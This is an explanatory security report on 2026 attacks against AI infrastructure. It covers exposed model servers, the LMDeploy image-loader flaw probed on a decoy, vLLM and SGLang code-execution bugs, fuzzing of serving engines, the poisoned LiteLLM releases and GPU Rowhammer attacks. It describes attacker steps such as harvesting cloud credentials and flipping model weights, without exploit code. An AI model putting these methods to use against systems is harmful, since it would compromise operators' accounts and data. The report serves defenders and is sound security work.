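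The type of network doesn't reliably show who owns a server, though, because a hobbyist can rent a cloud machine and an employee can run a company pilot from home. How long a server stays online matters more, because an attacker gains little from a computer reachable for one evening. The roughly 23,000 hosts that SentinelOne observed more than 100 times made up 13% of the total but 76% of all observations. SentinelOne finds that these always-on machines behave more like cloud services than home computers.

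Intruder, a security company, found more than 90 exposed chatbot systems in sectors such as government, marketing and finance, whose workflows and connections outsiders could change. Gund and Maniath, writing for Microsoft (2026), described investigations of real deployments of a gateway, a document-search system and a workflow tool. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers also stole prompts from three hosting firms, whose whole business is running models. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to such firms, stopped offering 125 of its endpoints to customers who require that nobody keep their data.

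Office software also makes up a large part of the newer counts. The most common product in Censys's July 2026 data was n8n, with 113,926 exposed servers. It connects AI models to tools such as Slack, Google Drive and databases, and stores the credentials for them. Censys could read the version number on 89% of these servers, and 76% of those were running a release with at least one critical flaw, although attackers can exploit some of these flaws only under particular settings. The reply is probably right about the number of Ollama servers, but it gives companies little reassurance. No scan has yet shown what share of firms has such a server.

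### Servers missing from the inventory

Companies protect their systems on the assumption that they know what software they run. If a server is missing from the inventory, administrators can't update it or take it offline. Installing server software once took enough time, money and specialist help that it left a record of approvals. Ollama is free, so installing it creates no purchase order. Hinton writes that developers with an AI coding assistant can now set up such software in an afternoon, often with permissive settings. Censys calls the result "shadow AI". In *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026), Censys chief executive Zakir Durumeric says companies were already struggling to keep track of their software before employees began building AI applications.

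The owner of an open server can easily close it by restoring the local-only setting or putting it behind a private network or a proxy with a login. Finding every open server is harder. A company has to search every port on its own addresses, because checking only Ollama's usual port would miss many servers, and it has to search inside its network too. Wiz recommends giving every AI tool an owner, monitoring and a security review. This work is ongoing because employees can add new servers at any time.

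Insurers have started to check for exposed AI software themselves. Hinton points out that an application form for cyber insurance captures only what the applicant knows. In September 2026, the risk-analysis company KYND launched a service that detects AI software on a company's public addresses without asking the company, so an insurer could now learn about a forgotten model server before its client does.

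## LMDeploy: attacked within thirteen hours of disclosure

A company that knows about every model server it runs still has to fix each one before an attacker reaches it. Users of LMDeploy, an open-source model server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had little time to do this. On the afternoon of 21 April 2026, GitHub added a flaw in LMDeploy to its main database of security advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw and its fix. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, put a decoy LMDeploy server online shortly afterwards. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that someone attacked the decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub added the advisory.

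Attackers targeted LMDeploy even though it is less popular than other programs of its kind, so operators cannot assume that attackers will concentrate on the better-known ones. By GitHub's popularity count, LMDeploy has roughly a tenth of the following of vLLM or Ollama, although the package tracker Ecosyste.ms recorded about 112,000 downloads in a month.

### An image loader that fetched any address

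LMDeploy can run vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A user can send a picture's web address, and the server fetches the picture. According to GitHub's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), the code never checked where an address led, so the server would also fetch addresses inside the operator's network. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. If an attacker sent the address of an internal database, even an error message would reveal that the database was there.

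The most valuable internal address on a rented cloud machine is usually the metadata service, where programs on the machine get temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. The older version of Amazon's service requires no password, on the assumption that only programs on the machine can send it requests. Sysdig notes that machines running vision models often have broad rights over stored models and training data, so one successful request could compromise the whole account.

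By default, LMDeploy listened on all of the machine's network connections and did not require a key, which made the flaw easier to reach. The Hacker News (2026) reported a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is high but not critical. A company that rushes only critical fixes would have left this one for its next routine update.

### Several dates for one warning

The figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes depends on which notice counts as the disclosure. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, another cloud-security company, had demonstrated the flaw on 4 February. LMDeploy's developers released a repaired version, 0.12.3, on 8 April and published an advisory on the project's own page on 18 April. The US vulnerability database listed the flaw on 20 April, and GitHub's main database listed it on 21 April. Sysdig counts from the GitHub listing because people can find a project's own advisories only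 by watching that project. Counted from the advisory on the project's page, the attack came after about three and a half days, and only the attacker knows which notice prompted it.

The fix was therefore two weeks old when the attack came, and a company that installed every new release within that time would have been safe without reading any advisory. However, according to an April notice on PyPI, the site from which most people install Python software, LMDeploy had used up its storage there and temporarily could not upload new versions. Users could still download them from GitHub, but an automatic update from PyPI might have found nothing new. DepScope's *lmdeploy*, a page that tracks the package, listed version 0.12.3 about two hours after the first attack, but this does not establish when the version became available on PyPI.

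The advisory contained a sample attack, and the attacker's first request specified the same model and internal address as the sample. Almost ten hours before the attack, MITRE's catalogue record had also marked the flaw as having a working demonstration. Sysdig stresses that no exploit code was public at the time, which is true only of the usual collections of such code. An advisory this detailed may well be enough for a commercial language model to write an attack, as Sysdig argues, but this attacker could have copied the sample by hand, so the case is weak evidence that AI shortened the delay. Leaving the sample out might have given users a little more time, but not much, since the fix was public.

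### Eight minutes of searching

The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. The first was an attempt to collect the decoy's Amazon credentials. The second checked for Redis, a data store that often runs beside a model server and holds recent prompts. The attacker then made the server contact an outside address that logs incoming connections, a standard way to confirm that the flaw works and that the server can connect to the internet.

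Next, the attacker requested the server's list of functions and tried one that disconnects machines working together on the same model. By default, that function required no login either. An attacker who knew or guessed the name of a connected machine could have used it to disrupt the service. The session ended with three quick checks for other programs on the same machine, including a MySQL database. Sysdig takes the timing of these checks as a sign that a script ran them.

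The attacker was using the image loader to map a private network from outside, rather than to load pictures. Such a map is useful preparation for a larger break-in. Anyone who checked only the model's answers for misuse would have been unlikely to notice.

### One decoy and one attacker

Sysdig recorded at least one person attacking LMDeploy within 13 hours of the main advisory. The first attack may have come earlier, because the decoy did not exist before the advisory and Sysdig could see only its own machines.

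The record provides much less evidence of attacks on real users. All ten requests came from one IP address in Hong Kong, which the attacker may have rented or used as a relay. Sysdig names no victim, and when it published its report, the flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. The average LMDeploy server may not have been attacked for weeks, or at all.

Even so, the attacker found a new decoy within hours. Someone trying only a handful of addresses would be unlikely to find it that quickly, so the attacker was probably searching widely. Internet scans find hundreds of thousands of AI services. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing their speed, but it published the time of each request and reports similarly fast attacks on other AI tools over the previous six months. For planning, 12 hours and 31 minutes is best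 read as an example of how soon an attack can come rather than an estimate of the usual time.

### Patching by the calendar

Many organisations install security fixes in scheduled rounds, which assumes that some time will pass between a published warning and the first attack. The exposure formula, time to patch minus time to first attack, gives how long different schedules would have left systems exposed after an attack that came 12 hours and 31 minutes (0.52 days) after disclosure.

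Exposure is longest when the warning arrives just after a round, so that the company waits a full cycle for the next one. For a 30-day cycle, that gives 30 − 0.52 = 29.5 days. A warning is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, so the average is lower. If the cycle lasts C days and the first attack comes after a days, the next round comes too late with a probability of (C − a)/C. In those cases the exposure averages (C − a)/2. Multiplying the two gives the average over all cases:

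**average exposure = (C − a)² / 2C**

| Time between rounds | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.5 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 3.0 days |
| 15 days | 14.5 days | 7.0 days |
| 30 days | 29.5 days | 14.5 days |

Halving a 30-day cycle therefore still leaves up to two weeks of exposure, and the attacker on Sysdig's decoy needed less than nine minutes. The same change would once have helped far more. If the first attack came on day 20, moving from 30 days to 15 would cut the longest exposure from 10 days to zero. When the first attack comes on the first day, a shorter cycle reduces exposure but cannot rule it out, and even a company that patches every day has only about an even chance of avoiding it.

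The table applies to companies that act only on published warnings. A company that installed new releases every week would have had LMDeploy 0.12.3 in place before the attack, provided it could get the file. But someone has to check that each new version works with the company's models, and LMDeploy releases one every 15 days on average, according to the release tracker releasealert.dev.

### Video input and borrowed decoders

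A company could accept that in a rare emergency, but serious flaws keep turning up in model servers, partly because of the input they accept. A text-only server just has to process a string of characters, while one that accepts pictures, sound and video needs a decoder for each file format. Decoders are complicated programs with a long history of security flaws.

vLLM had a flaw of this kind from version 0.8.3 until the developers fixed it in 0.14.1. GitHub's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), published on 2 February, describes two weaknesses that an attacker could combine. The first was that when a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that revealed a location in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable locations so that attackers cannot target them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak cut the number of guesses needed from 4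 billion to about eight. The second weakness was in a video decoder, which could write more data than its allotted space could hold and overwrite neighbouring memory. Together, the two weaknesses let an attacker run code on the server remotely through a single crafted video.

The faulty decoder came from FFmpeg, a collection of decoders. vLLM passes video to OpenCV, an image-processing library that includes its own copy of FFmpeg. A company whose inventory lists vLLM may not know that it also runs FFmpeg, and a fix to FFmpeg does not protect the company until OpenCV or vLLM adopts it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor a mistake by a user. Switching on vLLM's optional key did not help, since one route into the server processed the video before checking the key. But the flaw affected only servers that ran a video model, so many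 vLLM users were never at risk.

### One unsafe pattern in several engines

Model servers also exchange data internally, because a large model runs as several processes, often on several machines, that constantly send one another messages. Many servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version includes a function that unpacks messages with pickle, a format that can run code during unpacking. This is harmless when all the senders are trusted, but it allows remote code execution if an outsider can reach the connection and nothing checks the sender.

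Oligo Security, which uncovered the attacks on Ray, found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in one engine after another. It called the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used engine, began "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. When Dong and colleagues compared LLaMA-Factory with ms-swift, they had to search for the same mistake in different code, whereas these engines shared the code itself.

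Each project had to fix its own code. Meta switched to a safer format in October 2024. vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM followed with fixes in May 2025, and Modular in June. When The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings that November, Oligo still considered SGLang's fixes incomplete, and Microsoft had not fixed Sarathi-Serve, a research project. Meta's flaw had received two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3, so a company that prioritises fixes by score could have treated it as either routine or urgent.

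INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates another SGLang flaw of this type to March 2026, 17 months after Meta's repair. It affected the part of SGLang that generates images and other media. Orca Security found it along with a similar flaw in a feature that splits the work between machines. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, has since described another in SGLang's backup system for large models. An attacker can use these flaws only if the affected feature is running and reachable over the network.

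Oligo's evidence of copying is stronger than its evidence of harm. It found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet but does not say how many belonged to vulnerable model servers. It demonstrated takeovers on its own machines and reports no attack on a real user.

According to Oligo, developers of these engines copy whatever makes a rival fast because they compete on speed, not because they are careless. The documentation for the unsafe function rarely warns them, and coding assistants tend to repeat the same common examples. For an organisation that runs several engines, a warning about one is a reason to examine the others, whether or not the catalogue lists them.

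### Bugs that appear only under load

Engines become faster partly by sharing work between users. They process several requests together and cache intermediate results, so they do not have to repeat the calculation when two requests begin with the same text. Tests that send one request at a time cannot show whether this sharing is safe.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that fuzzes these systems, meaning it sends them large numbers of varied inputs and watches for failures. Each input is a timed sequence of requests from several users. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or cancels requests and splices sequences together, favouring sequences that put the server under unusual pressure.

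Because a model can give different answers to the same question, GRIEF has to separate bugs from ordinary variation. It replays a suspicious sequence with random choice switched off and finds the first token (a word or part of a word) at which the two answers differ. It then compares the log-probabilities, a measure of how likely the model considers each token, that the replay assigns to the two candidates:

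**Δ = log-probability of the new token − log-probability of the original token**

If the original token is still among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, the choice was nearly a tie and GRIEF dismisses the case. Otherwise, it treats the difference as a fault in the server. The rule will miss some real bugs but makes false alarms less likely.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers confirmed 10 and two have CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type accounts for only 13:

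- Seven let one request disturb the stored state of another. The developers confirmed all seven.
- Four let one user slow down everyone else, two of them confirmed.
- Two crashed or froze the server, one of them confirmed.

In the first group, a disturbed request could return a fluent wrong answer. One model was asked to add up a number of baby clothes. It answered 87 when the request ran alone, but 63 in all ten trials when a second user's request ran alongside it. The server reported no error. Three unrelated trigger texts produced exactly the same output, so the attacker could corrupt the answer but not choose its content.

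One of the slowdowns nearly halted service to other clients. Before the attack, eight ordinary clients completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. One attacker then sent valid requests, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal when the attacker stopped. GRIEF found the crash in SGLang in about two minutes. The crash required a particular mixture of requests, each of which the server accepted without trouble on its own.

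Zhao and colleagues tested only their own servers, and a commercial service may limit requests in ways that would block some of these attacks. Two engines are also a small sample. But 10 confirmed bugs from two eight-hour runs suggest that many more remain, and after each new advisory, companies have to patch before attackers exploit the bug.

### Protection that does not wait for a patch

The April fix for LMDeploy was incomplete. It checked the address in a request but not any address the server was then redirected to, so an attacker could supply a harmless-looking public address that redirected the server to an internal one. Wiz's *CVE-2026-63764* records that this flaw was reported to the developers on 12 June and became public on 18 July. When OX Security's *Breaking News* described it, the developers had added a repair to the project's code but had not yet released a version containing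 it, so even companies that had patched within hours in April were vulnerable.

Some protections would have worked on both occasions without anyone needing to know about the flaw. Amazon offers a newer version of its metadata service that requires a token, which an attacker cannot obtain through this kind of flaw. Sysdig considers enforcing this version the most cost-effective measure. Doing so requires changing the settings, after checking that nothing else on the machine depends on the old version.

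Sysdig also recommends letting model servers connect only to the places where the company keeps its models and logs. This is more disruptive, because users must then upload pictures instead of sending links to pictures on the public web. The restriction should also make the vLLM video flaw harder to exploit, since the malicious file would normally come from an address that the attacker supplies.

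Neither measure helps against the bugs that GRIEF found, because the attacker is an ordinary user sending valid requests. Until the developers fix such bugs, the surest protection is to put users who must not affect one another on separate servers, though this gives up much of the money saved by sharing.

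## LiteLLM: one gateway holding many keys

Installing the newest version quickly was the safest course for LMDeploy users, but on two days in 2026 the newest version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway, was malicious. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, many of them automatic.

### What passes through a gateway

Without a gateway, every team in a company needs its own keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and every program has to follow each provider's format. With LiteLLM, programs send all their requests to one gateway, which picks the provider, adds the company's key, forwards the request and records the cost. Staff get virtual keys, which work only at the gateway and can carry a spending limit. If a virtual key leaks, an administrator can cancel it without changing the provider's key, which improves security as long as the gateway itself is safe.

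The drawback of a gateway is that it concentrates secrets and traffic in one place. According to Gund and Maniath, it may hold the provider keys, the master key that controls the gateway, the records of virtual keys and the password to the database behind it. Every prompt also passes through it, so even ordinary bugs can have wide effects. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that some custom safety filters had caused the gateway to copy users' keys, in readable form, into its own logs. In July, a faulty update prevented earlier work from being reused in some coding sessions. The customers who reported it saw their teams' daily spending double or triple, although the answers stayed correct.

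### From a security scanner to a poisoned release

The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically each time they build a new version. The build system also holds the keys for publishing that version, so a malicious scanner may be able to read them.

Snyk (2026) dates the first break-in to 1 March, when attackers exploited an unsafe automatic workflow in Trivy's code project and obtained credentials. Aqua Security did not replace all of the credentials, and Wiz (2026) attributes the next stage to this. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy and redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code (Akamai (2026) counts 76 of 77), so a project that requested an older version by its label could also get the malicious code.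 Aqua tried to shut the attackers out, but on 22 March they published two more poisoned Trivy images and some of Aqua's internal code. Aqua took this as confirmation that the attackers had regained access.

LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the scanner then stole the key for publishing on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify three weaknesses that allowed this. They run the company behind LiteLLM, and their account is frank:

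- All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could reach keys that only the publishing step needed.
- The publishing keys were permanent.
- Nobody had fixed the version of Trivy.

The accounts agree that the key leaked through Trivy but disagree on which build service the theft happened in. Snyk places it in GitHub's, while Dholakia and Jaff write that everything ran on CircleCI.

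The attackers used the key to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. They uploaded version 1.82.8 soon afterwards.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads.

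The download count fits 152 minutes better than 40. At 15 to 20 million installations a week, LiteLLM normally gets between 1,500 and 2,000 a minute. If all 119,000 downloads had come within 40 minutes, the rate would have been almost 3,000 a minute, far above normal. Over 152 minutes, the rate would have been about 780 a minute, which is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations take the newest version.

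The number of victims is unknown. It can't be inferred from download counts, because one automated system can download the same file many times and the malware had to run to do harm. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

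The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to other machines, and secrets stored in a program's settings. It encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. A company could have its keys stolen even if it had not chosen LiteLLM, because other AI packages install it as a component. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package, were not affected because the image specified the exact version of each component.

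People noticed the malware because of the attackers' own mistake, a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed (Trend Micro, 2026). Without the bug, it might have stayed up much longer. The research company FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI. Its report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), also describes hundreds of bots flooding the public discussion of the attack, which the project owner's account then closed.

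### Who confirmed harm

Aqua, LiteLLM and Telnyx all confirmed that attackers had compromised them. Telnyx is a communications company, and the attackers poisoned its Python package after another key leaked through Trivy. The poisoned package stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

Confirmed downstream losses are harder to find. Reports have linked the attack to a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. LiteLLM's and PyPI's accounts don't mention Mercor, so they neither support the link nor rule it out.

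On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were part of TeamPCP. The charges against the younger man include dealing with proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes a police statement that the group's software was allegedly used "to rob thousands of global businesses". The allegation covers a series of attacks, so it doesn't show how many of those businesses lost anything through LiteLLM.

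The cleanup is better documented. LiteLLM told anyone who had run either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. The company stopped releasing software for six days, hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and rebuilt its release system.

### A break-in through the gateway's own flaws

In August, Gund and Maniath described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway that did not involve a poisoned release. They think the attackers probably combined two flaws. The first, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone with a valid key run commands through a function for testing connections to outside tools. The second, CVE-2026-48710, is in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. Starlette did not properly check the part of a request that names the intended website, so in some installations a stranger could bypass the login.

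CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* credits the security company Horizon3.ai with showing how the two flaws can be combined. The Starlette flaw alone scored 6.5 out of 10 for severity, but the combination scored 10.

The attackers first read the running gateway's settings, picked out anything that looked like a key or password, and tried three ways of sending it out in case a firewall blocked one. They then installed a program disguised as a normal system service, removed other criminals' cryptocurrency miners and prepared the machine to run their own. They used the database password they had found at the start to copy the gateway's tables of models and virtual keys. Finally, they added their own login key so that they could return. Attackers took similar steps on Wiz's decoys.

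Removing the miner alone would not have shut the attackers out, and replacing stolen keys too early can also fail. In a second case, attackers broke into RAGFlow, a system for searching documents with AI, and hid code in the part where administrators enter provider keys. The code copied each new key as someone typed it in and could survive a restart. A company that replaced its stolen keys before rebuilding the compromised machine would have exposed the new ones too.

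### Updating too early and too late

In the March attack, a trusted source distributed the malware, and automated systems installed it within minutes. Many organisations assume that the newest version from a trusted source is the safest, which was false in this case. PyPI warns that such attacks can lead to further attacks, since attackers can use keys stolen from one developer to poison that developer's packages and steal more keys.

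Staying on an old version also left companies vulnerable, even if they had followed LiteLLM's advice. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to keep their installation on a known safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier", or on a later one that it had verified. According to CybelAngel, CVE-2026-42271 affects every version from 1.74.2 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack. Both were free of the malware but contained the flaw that Microsoft later linked to the August break-in.

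On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new flaws in LiteLLM and told users to patch immediately. A week later, on 21 October, attackers released a poisoned version, 1.107.0. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (Socket, 2026) found that this time the attack had also reached the Docker images. The poisoned version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to the German news report *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer. The labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them, so even users who had chosen the stable version could get the malware. The malware stole provider keys from the gateway's database, along with much else, and installed a back door.

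The choice of how long to wait before installing a release can be written as a simple condition:

**time to detect a poisoned release < waiting period ≤ time to first attack on a fixed flaw**

The waiting period, the time taken to detect malware and the time until attackers first exploit a flaw are all measured from the release. A company that updates too soon may install malware before anyone has found it, while one that waits too long gives attackers time to exploit a flaw it could already have fixed. When detection comes later than the first attack, no single waiting period avoids both risks.

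In March, detection and removal took about two and a half hours. The attack on the decoy LMDeploy server came twelve and a half hours after the main advisory. If a fix and its advisory came out together and the first attack followed after the same interval, a six-hour wait would satisfy the condition. A three-day wait, the example PyPI uses, would leave the company exposed for 72 − 12.5 = 59.5 hours. But nobody knows in advance how long detection and removal will take or how soon the first attack will come, and the malware in March was removed quickly partly because it crashed machines.

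The time to first attack may be shrinking too. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks start after a fix is released rather than after the advisory is published, because attackers can use AI models to work out the flaw from the fix.

### Four remedies against two attacks

| Remedy | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pinned version | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
| Three-day waiting period | Avoids the malware | Avoids the malware |
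| Signed builds | Could reveal the unofficial upload | No help: the official system signed it |
| Short-lived publishing keys | Make the theft harder to use | No help: the attackers controlled the release system |

Pinning means telling a machine to install one exact version. The pin has to include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file or code, because someone can move a version label to different code, as happened in the Trivy attack. But a pin keeps out fixes as well as malware until someone changes it. LiteLLM has released a new version every week since April, so a company that tests each one before changing its pin has to test every week.

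A waiting period needs less attention, since the installer ignores releases that are too recent. PyPI recommends combining the waiting period with a check for known flaws so that security fixes do not wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose software updates, make this exception by default. The exception works only if the program knows that a release contains a security fix. If the maker publishes the fix before the advisory, the fix waits like any other update while attackers can already study it. An attacker who controls a project could also present a poisoned release as an urgent fix.

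Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware in time. Outside researchers scan new packages on PyPI, so detection need not depend on careless users installing them first. In March, though, only a crash exposed the attack, and malware that causes no crash could go undetected for longer than a three-day wait.

Signed builds let users check where a file came from. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack, and PyPI can record whether a package came through a project's usual release system. That record could have exposed the March packages, which the attackers uploaded directly. In October, however, LiteLLM found that its own system had "built, signed and published" the malware, so the signature was genuine. In November, the company stopped using a stored signing key. This removes one thing attackers could steal, but it would not stop a hijacked release system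 from signing malware.

*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) also lists reproducible builds among the defences. These let an outsider rebuild the program from its public code and check that the result matches the published file. They might have exposed the October release, because the attackers had built it from a different code repository. Somebody would still have had to make the comparison before users installed the release.

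Short-lived publishing keys expire soon after use, so a thief cannot use a stolen one later. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted them after March. They failed to protect LiteLLM in October because longer-lived keys still gave access to the system that requests the short-lived ones.

### How one old key defeated the new controls

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for AI coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

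On 10 October, the attackers used that key to enter the experimental system, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The system needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full access to every repository. It also bypassed the second login step, because the owner had completed that step when creating the token. The attackers used the token to steal tokens from two engineers.

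Normally, a LiteLLM release needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The relaxed rule shows how pressure to patch quickly can weaken protection against poisoned releases, but Jensen and Wang point out that the attackers could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. Cancelling the exposed key in May would have closed this route. After the attack, LiteLLM temporarily removed almost everyone from its GitHub organisation and began cancelling every token it had.

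### Giving some customers the fix first

LiteLLM was already testing another way out of the dilemma when the October attack came. On 6 October, it finished fixing a critical flaw that affected only customers with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach an affected gateway could become its administrator and, in some setups, run code on the machine. LiteLLM first gave these customers repaired versions through a private site, then released the fix and the advisory to everyone on 27 October. Customers running the private version also avoided the poisoned public release.

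The company considers the trial a success and plans to make it permanent for the most severe flaws. But engineers had to build, test and publish every release twice, and for three weeks the release team spent most of its time adapting fixes for older versions. LiteLLM calls that workload unsustainable. The hardest part was making sure each customer knew about the fix and had installed it, which prolonged the secrecy by a week.

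The October flaw affected only paying customers, so nobody else was left unprotected while those customers updated. If a flaw affected everyone, users of the free version would have to wait for the public release, unaware that a fix existed. LiteLLM is considering how to include them, but attackers could also get into a private site that was open to every user.

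## Shared graphics processors and the separation between customers

Unlike LiteLLM's users, a company that rents graphics processors often can't decide when to install a fix, because the provider controls much of the software and hardware that keeps customers apart. Researchers have broken that separation in containers, memory chips and model servers. Most of the barriers they broke were designed for a single trusted user or for ordinary processors.

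### How providers divide the machines

A provider can rent out a whole machine, or run several virtual machines on it and give each its own graphics processors. It can also put several customers' containers on one machine, or let customers take turns on a single chip. Some Nvidia chips can be split into partitions, each with its own share of the memory. Customers generally share more under the cheaper arrangements.

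A container gives the program inside it a limited view of the machine. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can affect every customer on that machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the other virtual machines. An attacker who takes over one virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the others.

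Further barriers protect the chip. The driver, which passes work to the graphics processor, helps set up tables of the memory each program may use, and the chip enforces those limits. A separate unit, the IOMMU, limits which parts of the computer's main memory the graphics processor can reach. Firmware, the software built into devices such as network cards, runs beneath these barriers. An intruder in the firmware may be able to get around them, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the intruder.

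### A container that ran code on its host

Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors. Before a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host machine with full administrator rights. In versions vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz named NVIDIAScape, the helper accepted some settings from the customer-supplied container image. A malicious image could therefore make the helper load code from the image and run it on the host with those rights.

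A company that builds all its own images has little reason to distrust them, but a cloud provider accepts images from strangers. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 by preventing an image's settings from reaching the helper.

The fix did not reach every provider. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested for the flaw in 2026 for the research firm SemiAnalysis and reported the results in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026). On several providers' machines, their test container gained administrator rights on the underlying system, which was a virtual machine. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine. Because it limited the damage when the container failed, they consider providers that rely on containers alone much less secure.

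### Changing a neighbour's memory without touching it

Memory protection checks which addresses a program uses. Rowhammer, an attack known on ordinary processors for over a decade, gets around this check because the attacker uses only permitted addresses. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program opens the same row repeatedly and very rapidly, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows, which may hold someone else's data, until some bits flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse.

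In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, the first such attack on an Nvidia graphics processor. They attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The memory had a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. The researchers overwhelmed this defence by also opening many decoy rows. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same university, reports that the attack produced two bit flips per memory bank, or about 16 per gigabyte.

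According to Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, a single flipped bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that the flip changed the exponent of a weight, the part of a stored number that sets its size. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply a number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 then becomes 32,768, and the error spreads through every later calculation that uses that weight.

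The attacker also has to share a card with the victim and get the victim's data into a vulnerable spot. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* describes how the researchers placed the data by exploiting how the card reuses freed memory. Even then, a model that suddenly gets almost everything wrong would attract attention, so GPUHammer was better suited to sabotage than to quiet manipulation.

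### From 16 flips to more than 100,000

Later attacks produced many more flips, as figures that Lin and colleagues collected from each team's paper show:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

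GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer also changed the aim of the attack by flipping bits in the tables that record which memory a program may use, which gave them control of the host computer. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that two of the attacks worked only with the IOMMU switched off, the default in the machine's start-up settings. GPUBreach worked even with it on.

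GPUThor got its higher numbers by making better use of the time between refreshes. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows as often as the rows beside the victim's data. Lin and colleagues found that the card's defence acted only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so they could spend longer on the rows beside the victim's data.

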